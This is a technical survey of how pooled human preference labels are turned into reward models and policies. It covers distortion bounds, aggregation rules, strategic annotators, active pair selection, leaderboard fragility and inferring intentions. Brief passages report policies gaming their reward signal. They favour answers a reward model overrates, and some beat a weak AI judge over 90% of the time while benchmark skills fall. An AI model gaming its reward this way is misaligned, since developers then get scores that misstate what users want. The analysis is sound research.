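A method's distortion is its worst result over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means the policy achieves half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume a person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). The larger β is, the more reliably a person chooses the option with higher utility.

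If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, achieves exactly this limit. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most the square of the limit if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the limit.

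| Chance of choosing a best-possible answer over a worst-possible one | β | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | At most 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | At most 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | At most 12.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 4.6 and 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.19 and each other answer's is about 0.08, yet every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50. With many answers, a method that uses only one vote per person can only guess which is A.

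RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model, and its distortion can then grow at least exponentially with β, as e^(Ω(β)). Suppose 4% of people value B at 1 and A and C at 0, while 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The starting model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C, but nearly all the labels compare A or B with C. With β = 4.6, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time. B therefore gets a higher score than A, and the policy moves towards B, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of A, which has 0.21. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both settings.

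An upper bound holds for every population that meets the assumptions. The bad results for RLHF show that damaging populations exist, but not that any real dataset resembles one. The exponential example requires labels on answers that the policy rarely gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when annotators compare the starting model's answers. In a milder simulation by Shirali and colleagues, three groups preferred long, short and medium-length text, and an ordinary reward model trained on their anonymous labels still agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs.

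The guarantee for Nash learning assumes unlimited data, one value of β for everybody and a policy that can represent any distribution over answers. Distortion also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, because it is a ratio of average utilities. Averages of 0.19 and 0.08 differ by a factor of more than 2, but if every answer were worth 1 unit more to everyone, the ratio would be 1.1. We can't tell from people's choices where zero is, so a distortion of 2.34 doesn't establish that people lose more than half of their satisfaction.

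### Borda count or average utility

These comparisons treat average utility as the right target. The case for it is that strong interests should count for more than mild ones, as with the students who need the grant. Shirali and colleagues add the technical argument that choices reveal each group's utilities only up to an added constant, and that weighted averages are the only way of combining those utilities that ranks answers the same way whatever the constants are. This excludes alternatives such as maximizing the utility of the worst-off group.

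But averaging utility requires a common scale for different people. The choice model measures utility relative to the noise in people's choices, so someone who chooses consistently counts as someone who cares deeply. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count avoids this because no person can add more to an answer's score than by ranking it first. If people always choose what they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile, which is the share of other answers it beats in each person's ranking, averaged over everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, only Borda count can be computed from win rates alone, so it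 is the only one that developers can apply to anonymous pairs.

The summaries example shows that pooled scores don't maximize average utility. A medium summary gives every group a utility of 1, while a long one gives a third of people 4 and everyone else 0, so the long summary has the higher average. The example is meant to illustrate the usual criticism that Borda count rewards blandness, but someone who cares about fairness could reasonably choose the medium summary. Multiplying the groups' utilities instead of adding them, a rule economists call Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning), also favors the medium summary. Whether failing to maximize the average is a fault depends on what a single answer for everyone ought to achieve.

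Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry to pooled labels has made this choice, usually without saying so. Shirali and colleagues also argue that nobody should take a trained policy to represent a population's collective interests, even when the aggregation is appropriate.

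### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Data needed beyond anonymous pairs | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution of scores for each answer | None | A warning that people disagree about an answer |
| Recovering hidden groups | Rankings of three or more answers, or several labels linked to each person | The groups' sizes and preferences, if they fit an assumed structure |
| Correcting the average | Two labels from the same person | An approximation to average utility |
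| A calibrated set of reward models | Several people's labels on each pair | Models that disagree as often as people do |
| Guarantees for listed groups | Each user's group memberships | A limit on the loss within every group |

**A distribution of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread ς. The probability that A beats B is then

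Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(ς_A² + ς_B²))

If A's mean score is 1, B's is 0 and both spreads are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If A is more divisive, with a spread of 3, it wins only 62% of the time. A cautious developer can rank answers by a low percentile instead of the mean. At the 1st percentile, the divisive A scores about −6 and B about −2.3, so B ranks higher.

On the relabelled HH-RLHF data, one version of the method scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of jailbreaks when it used the mean, and for 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, 2 percentage points below the ordinary model's. The method also detected the mixed criteria. In the version with means and spreads, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined.

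The impossibility result still applies to this method because it uses only anonymous comparisons. The method infers spreads by assuming a shape for each distribution and drawing the two scores independently, which ignores the possibility that the people who love A are the same people who hate B. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the estimated distributions are accurate.

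Pooled pairwise comparisons cannot always show which groups make up a population. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but asking each person for a full ranking would distinguish them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with the argument that developers need these richer labels when hidden groups differ. Raheja and Pochhi state that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

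That is true when comparisons aren't linked to the people who made them, but linking them can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the groups in some models where utility is a weighted sum of features, and that asking for the best of three answers works in others. A developer who knows the groups could then maximize average utility, the welfare of the worst-off group or another objective. Noise makes recovery harder, and the results depend on structural assumptions about the groups. Distinguishing groups that firmly disagree from people who waver is a separate problem. Saravanan and colleagues address it with repeated questions and abstentions instead of rankings.

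**Two labels from one person.** Shirali and colleagues correct DPO with a better approximation to the pooled win rate:

win rate ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V

Here g is the average utility gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO keeps only σ(g). Estimating V requires pairs of labels from the same person.

For example, suppose two equally large groups choose A over B 90% and 30% of the time. Their gaps are 2.20 and −0.85, so the true average gap is 0.67. The pooled win rate is 60%, which gives a gap of 0.41 under Bradley–Terry. A random person who judges the pair twice, independently, chooses A both times with probability 45%, compared with 36% if everyone were alike. The 9-point difference measures how much people differ, and using it in the formula raises the estimated gap to 0.70. In practice, a network estimates the 45% from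 labels on different pairs, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

If someone from every group labels every pair, the average gap can be recovered exactly. In the example, both groups choose A 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and both choose B 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7). The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of the two groups' gaps because multiplying odds adds their logarithms. Dividing by the number of groups gives an average of 0.67. In the simulation with three groups, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the method discards every case in which the groups disagree, which is 66% of cases in the two-group example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right optimum has to discard the split votes. Training a reward model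 for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding them, but requires more models.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several reward models instead of one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of models that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model, and can show users answers from several policies, let them pick a policy, or draw one at random.

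The number of models needed grows in proportion to one over the permitted average squared error and doesn't depend on the number of people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the practical method adds one model at a time, each trained on the remaining error. Calibration doesn't recover the real groups. In the example with rankings, half the people rank the answers B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. A set of two models, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, is perfectly calibrated to this population, even though neither model ranks B first.

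**Guarantees for listed groups.** A policy with low distortion for the whole population can still serve a small group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) addresses this problem for chatbots that know something about their users. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method uses one comparison per person to learn a policy that depends on the user's group memberships. With enough data, the policy's distortion within every listed group at once meets the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

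The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises as the smallest group shrinks. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The researchers simulated the comparisons from real ratings, so they could check the results against utilities not used in training. Four coffees are very different from a chatbot's open-ended answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups that aren't on the list.

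### The incentive to misreport

Annotators who know how their labels will be pooled may gain by lying. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C, two people rank them B, A, C, and everyone judges every pair. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two supporters of B falsely choose C over A, A's total falls to 6 and B comes first with 7, even though a majority still prefers A to B.

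Methods that account for how strongly people feel may be easier to exploit, because people can exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a method that estimates each annotator's utilities and maximizes a cautious estimate of their average. They construct a case in which one annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the trained policy provides almost none of the utility it could have.

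Removing annotators' incentive to lie can greatly reduce average utility. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever do better by misreporting, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

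One partial remedy is to estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer and take the median. If three annotators' weights are 1, 2 and 3, replacing the 3 with 300 moves the mean from 2 to 101 but leaves the median at 2. Under additional assumptions about which policies are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and labels grow. The method requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to estimate their preferences separately.

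These proofs don't address how often annotators misreport strategically. A paid annotator who labels a few hundred pairs among many thousands has little to gain from misreporting. The incentive is greater when a few people supply most of the labels, or when the voters have a stake in which answers win.

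## How the choice of answers and annotators changes the result

Even if every annotator is honest, pooled scores depend on which comparisons a developer collects. A preference dataset samples prompts, answers, pairings of those answers, and annotators, and each sample can bias the scores. If most prompts are about coding, a reward model will learn what people like in code and may apply it to poems. The choice of answers determines which alternatives each answer can be compared with. The pairings determine which win rates a misspecified model fits most closely, and how precisely the labels can be used to estimate the difference between two answers' scores. The choice of annotators determines whose preferences the scores average.

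### A few more copies of the worst answer

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the sample of answers changes which one comes first. Two equally large groups have these utilities for three answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Group 1 picks A over B 99.3% of the time and group 2 does so 0.2% of the time, so A beats B in 49.8% of the pooled labels. When the labels for the other pairs are pooled, A beats C 57.5% of the time and B beats C 52.0% of the time. B therefore narrowly beats A, even though A does better against C than B does.

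Fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, so the order of A and B depends on how often their opponent is C. Suppose the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, with A and B equally common. If C makes up 2% of the sample, A's average win rate is

0.49 × 50% + 0.49 × 49.8% + 0.02 × 57.5% = 50.05%

where a draw of A against itself counts as half a win.

| C's share of the sample | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | First place |
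|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | B |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | A |
| One third | 52.4% | 50.7% | A |

First place changes hands when C's share reaches about 3.7%. Nobody's preferences have changed, and B has the higher average utility throughout.

The scores hardly change near the switch from B to A. B leads by about 0.004 at 2%, and A leads by less than 0.001 at 4%. A developer who always serves the top-scoring answer would replace B with A, but a policy trained with the usual penalty would barely change. The damage is greater when all three answers are equally common. With equal starting probabilities and τ = 1, training on average utility would produce a policy that gives B 51% of the time and A 31%, while training on the fitted scores would produce one that gives B 34% of the time and A 37%.

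Unlimited data wouldn't help. More labels would make the estimated win rates in the table more precise, but the fit would still weight each pair by its share of the sample.

If a single population followed Bradley–Terry, the mix of opponents would not change how answers rank by average win rate. An answer with higher utility has a better chance against every opponent, so it has a higher average against any mix of them. If B beat A even narrowly, B would also do better than A against C. This no longer holds when the two groups are pooled.

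The order also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When all three answers are equally common, doubling the noise puts B back in first place. Shirali and colleagues similarly found that, in the Pew survey about electric vehicles, shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between the four answers changed which one had the highest Borda count.

### Comparison graphs

A comparison graph has a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that annotators have compared. If the graph splits into separate clusters, the labels can't put all the answers on one scale, just as they can't put the scores for different prompts on one scale. Ordinary preference data consist almost entirely of small clusters, connected only by the reward model's features.

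Having only a few comparisons between clusters of answers is nearly as bad as having none. Suppose annotators compare A with B 1,000 times, C with D 1,000 times, and B with C only 10 times, and every pair is close to even. The standard error of a score gap estimated from n comparisons is about 2/√n, which is 0.06 for A and B and for C and D, but 0.63 for B and C. The variances add along the chain, so the gap between A and D has a standard error of 0.64. An error of that size makes an even match look like 65 to 35. Spreading the same 2,010 comparisons equally over the three pairs would cut the standard error for A and D to 0.13.

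Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to reward models with a measure they call connectivity. Take any two scoring functions, f and g, that the network could learn. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test answers)

If two functions disagree about the test answers but give the same gap for every compared pair, connectivity is zero and the data fit both equally well. For a fixed list of answers with one score each, connectivity is equivalent to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a graph in two. In the example with A, B, C and D, spreading the labels equally raises the Fiedler value about 40-fold.

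The other quantity that matters is the margin, which is the true score gap between two answers. An estimate puts a pair in the wrong order only if its error is larger than the margin. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if Bradley–Terry is correct, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of k or more) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whatever k gives the best result. Complexity reflects how flexible the network is, and falls as labels accumulate.

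The simulations supported both parts of the formula. Spacing the true scores evenly while keeping their order improved accuracy, mostly when labels were scarce. Connectivity fell when the losing answers came almost entirely from the worst or the best available. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

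They also trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four models on answers from UltraFeedback, using labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

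HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so their pairs cover fewer of the ways that answers to general instructions differ. SHP had the smallest margins but the best connectivity, and came second. This fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. The model trained on UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test came from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The margins also come from learned scores, because the true scores are unknown.

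### Choosing pairs on a fixed budget

Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 labels. A developer who can't collect that many can pick pairs at random, run a tournament, or use the existing labels to choose the pair that should be most informative to label next.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated different ways of choosing which pairs to compare, using 100 items whose true values they knew. A Swiss tournament, borrowed from chess, pairs items with similar running scores in each round. Their own variant, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs whose predicted result is closest to even. In a test meant to give each method about 550 comparisons, both Swiss methods recovered the true values better than Bradley–Terry did from random pairs. Starting with random rounds and then switching to a Swiss tournament did worse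 than Bradley–Terry.

They also report that Swiss InfoGain beat methods that used all 4,950 pairs, with a ninth of the data. Elsewhere, however, they put its average use at just under 2,500 comparisons, and their other efficiency figures rely on that number. By that number, the saving is about half. Swiss InfoGain still has a large advantage over random pairing, since Bradley–Terry needed more than 17,500 random comparisons to do better. However, annotators have to work in rounds, because each round's pairs depend on earlier results.

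The best rule for choosing which pairs to compare depends on how noisy the labels are. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items. At low and moderate noise, always choosing the pair whose winner was hardest to predict gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, that rule used labels on pairs that were close to coin tosses, and a rule designed to spread the scores apart relative to their uncertainty gave better rankings. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the first rule covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random raised coverage to 72% but didn't improve the ranking.

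Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to rules that simply pick the pair with the widest error bar. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The wider error bar belongs to a pair whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest value of

width of the error bar − size of the estimated gap

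which is −1 for the clear pair and 0.8 for the doubtful one. In their theoretical example, the labels for one pair reveal nothing about any other. With 100 pairs, of which 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1, the number of labels needed grows like 100/0.1², or 10,000, for a rule based on width alone. For theirs it grows like 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the goal is to get every pair in the right order. A policy loses little if it gets a near tie wrong, so a developer who cares about the size of mistakes may not want to spend so many labels on one.

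Gains from active selection in simulated rankings may not carry over to language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which a judge labels fresh answers from the current policy in every round. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It most clearly helped one small model, Gemma 2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but not with active selection.

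Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picked uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score. They didn't test Zhao and Jun's rule, which favours small gaps. All their labels came from AI judges. If each label required a doctor's time instead, 20 times the computing might be a small part of the cost.

### What targeting does to a misspecified model

In Shirali and colleagues' example, A against B is the closest pair, so a rule that selects pairs whose winner is uncertain will collect most of its labels there. A comes first when all pairs have the same number of labels, but B comes first once A against B has more than about 13 times as many labels as each of the others. B has the higher average utility in this example, but the targeted rule favours it only by luck.

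Targeting can also stop errors from cancelling out, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out. For example, an AI judge might choose long answers 10 percentage points too often on coding prompts and 10 points too rarely on poetry prompts. In an even mix of prompts, these errors average out to zero. If the selection rule scores poetry as more uncertain and takes 80% of its pairs from there, the judge chooses long answers 6 points too rarely on average.

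Targeted sampling can still be worthwhile when the statistical model is wrong. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), which is related to choosing which AI model should handle a prompt, reports simulations in which adaptive sampling kept its advantage over uniform sampling even when the statistical model was misspecified. Several existing rules for choosing informative pairs did consistently worse in some settings when combined with Bradley–Terry.

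Error bars must also be calculated differently when the choice of each pair depends on earlier labels. The guarantee for Zhao and Jun's main method holds only for pairs chosen without looking at the labels, so the method ends by repeating all the comparisons from its main phase to get fresh labels. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing in educational testing artificially inflates reliability scores. A developer can guard against these problems by reserving some randomly chosen pairs for testing.

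### Who judges

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group 1, which prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and 20% belong to group 2, which prefers A 30% of the time. Overall, the annotators would choose A 62% of the time. If the AI's users are half group 1 and half group 2, they would choose A 50% of the time.

Reweighting corrects this by counting each group 1 label as 0.625 of a label and each group 2 label as 2.5. The weighted result is 50%, but 1,000 weighted labels give only about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. If only 2% of annotators belonged to group 2, each of their labels would have to count as 25, and 1,000 labels would give only about as much precision as 78.

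If group 2 had no annotators, reweighting could not make up for it. Reweighting also works only if the annotators in each group are typical of that group. People who take paid labelling work may be more patient, or more used to chatbots, than others of the same age and country, and weights based on age and country won't correct for that. Even perfect weights don't turn pooled scores into average utilities.

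### Who writes the prompts

On many platforms, people judge answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) that this can confound the data, meaning that something about the users affects both what they ask and what they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers.

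Suppose half of all users are experts, but experts write 90% of the specialized medical prompts. Experts choose the technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time, while other users would choose it 20% of the time. The technical answer then receives 74% of the labels, although the whole population would split evenly. The 74% figure is right for the people who currently ask such questions, but wrong if the developer applies it to a different audience, such as patients who start asking the same questions.

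Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to analyse the problem. They consider the label each person would give to every possible prompt and pair of answers, of which the data record only a tiny part. The recorded win rates match those of the whole population if each recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair, the texts people see are unrelated to their preferences, and every combination of texts has some chance of appearing. If the developer knows how the users differ, such as in expertise, the last two conditions only need to hold within each kind of user. Assigning prompts at random also removes the confounding between texts and preferences, but people may then judge answers to questions they would never ask.

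One case study used Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled HH-RLHF data, with imagined users whose goal was either helpfulness or harmlessness. It varied how often the type of prompt matched the user's goal, which the reward models received as an input. In the published dataset, the two always match. Every model trained on data with this perfect match had an accuracy below 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging how helpful an answer is to a prompt meant to provoke harm.

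Accuracy on these cases rose as the training data included more of them. A network with a separate output for each goal did better than one that received the goal along with the text. Training it to discard clues about the type of prompt helped further, especially when confounding was strong. But these methods require each user's goal as an input, and ordinary preference data don't include it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices, or inferring their goals from their background and past behaviour.

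### Answers outside the sample

Training a policy changes the answers it gives, so the reward model must score texts that are less and less like the ones annotators judged. Suppose the truthful answers in a dataset are usually also the ones that follow instructions. The labels then contain little evidence about which quality annotators were rewarding. This hardly matters while the two qualities occur together, but a policy might learn to follow instructions while making things up.

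Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true score as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and chose training sets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. They tested the reward models on new answers with the same correlation as the training set, and on answers where a high rating for one quality tended to go with a low rating for the other.

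| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. A test on held-out pairs from the same dataset would miss most of the problem, because accuracy on those pairs barely falls as the correlation rises.

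Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. For example, among 100 equally good answers, 90 might resemble the training data and have scores with a typical error of 0.5, while the other 10 are unusual and have scores with a typical error of 2. One of the 10 unusual answers will then get the highest score about 95% of the time, and the best-scoring of those 10 will be overrated by about 3 points on average. The usual penalty limits this effect.

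Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers, but this works only if the judge can assess those answers. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the policies received fresh labels in every round. Some policies trained on the weakest AI judge's labels won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points.

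### How few votes decide a ranking

Public rankings of AI models also come from Bradley–Terry scores, and a few comparisons can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to check that the leader changes. The changes it finds are therefore real, but it might miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

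| Ranking | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena data are from the GPT-4 era. The second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost the two decisive votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such unexpected losses lower a model's score sharply. When these two votes were removed, the model overtook GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of GPT-4.

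Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. A fragile ranking doesn't have to come from careless voting, since first place in the basketball ranking depended on 17 games, and basketball games have clear winners. Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking based on confidence intervals, but Huang and colleagues found cases in that ranking too where a model no longer held first place alone after they removed a small share of votes.

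They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so a near tie at the top is less likely.

Adding competitors can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Perlitz and colleagues of rankings based on average win rate, a method related to Borda count. A developer can move a model up such a ranking by entering many slightly weaker models for it to beat.

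## From scores to intentions

Even if a developer solved every problem described so far, the scores wouldn't show what the annotators wanted. The developer could have unlimited labels, careful annotators who are typical of the AI's users, and a fitted model that predicts every choice exactly, but each choice would still depend on two unknowns: what the person wants and how those wants lead to a choice.

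### One choice, two unknowns

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second unknown a planner, meaning everything that turns a person's goals into behaviour, including skill, habits and biases. The paper proves that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner always produces the behaviour the person showed, whatever the goal.

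A less trivial version reverses both what the annotator wants and how they choose. The annotator in the South African record preferred the answer that named Ramaphosa. This person may want correct answers and pick the better one by that standard, or may want incorrect answers and always pick the worse one by that standard. Both accounts predict the same click on every pair, so no number of further labels could separate them. The same double reversal came up in estimating annotators' reliability, where researchers had to assume that most annotators are honest.

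Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first account to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd accounts are even shorter, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that the person wants to do exactly what they did. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every account has to contain in some form, so no account can be much shorter.

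A sensible account has to include details about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how strong such effects are for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect sensible accounts to be longer than absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a number's sign take little code.

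The ambiguity could lead to large losses. If an AI's designers assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the AI does, some goal consistent with all the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a sensible choice. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Asking annotators about their intentions doesn't remove the need for them, because an answer such as "I clicked the wrong one" is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

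A human model is the full set of assumptions about how a person's wants, beliefs and mistakes produce choices. Labels support conclusions about intentions only when combined with a human model. Assuming that people usually pick what they prefer is enough to rule out the implausible idea that annotators want the opposite of what they click, but not to settle whether they chose a long answer because they wanted detail or because they mistook length for quality.

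### The usual human model

Most reward learning assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e^(β × value of the option)

With two answers, this model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by β, the rationality parameter. When β is 0, a person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the better option. The model assumes that people know what they want, and that their mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake.

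*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, so the Boltzmann model doesn't capture people with limited knowledge or attention. Someone who can't tell which medical answer is right makes different mistakes from the random ones the model allows for, and may make the same one every time.

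Engineers normally use one β for the whole dataset. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it for labels that a cognitive bias has probably affected. For a score gap of 1, the model predicts that 73% of people choose the better answer when β = 1, and 56% when β = 0.25. When two answers have equal scores, a label with β = 0.25 moves the scores a quarter as much as one with β = 1. Lowering β reduces the effect of a biased label but can't reverse it, so if a bias makes most annotators choose the worse answer, any positive β still moves the scores in the wrong direction. The method also needs some way to identify the biased labels, which requires an assumption about the planner.

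### Judging the outcome or the decision

An AI agent that drives a car or operates software acts in many steps, and annotators often compare short segments of its behaviour. The standard assumption is that they judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

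regret = best total achievable from the start − (rewards in the segment + best total achievable from its end)

and the probability of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 is σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

Their example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and ends up about to crash. In the second, it starts out heading for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape scores −1 and a crash −10, the crash after the first clip is unavoidable, and the scrape in the second was the best possible outcome.

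| | Rewards in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first clip, since nothing bad has happened in it yet, while the regret model predicts that more than 99.99% will prefer the second.

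Suppose an annotator prefers the escape, and an engineer fits a reward that can depend only on scrapes and crashes. If the engineer assumes partial return, the clip with a scrape must have a higher total reward than the clip without one, so the fitted reward for a scrape is positive. A car trained on that reward would learn to scrape walls. An engineer who assumes regret would conclude from the same label that the annotator wants to avoid crashes and will accept a scrape to do so.

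Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Choices based on partial return don't always allow this. If all segments have ten steps, adding 2 points to the reward for every step adds 20 to every total and changes no predicted choice. But it can turn a penalty of 1 point a step, which encourages an AI to finish quickly, into a bonus of 1 point, which encourages it to take longer.

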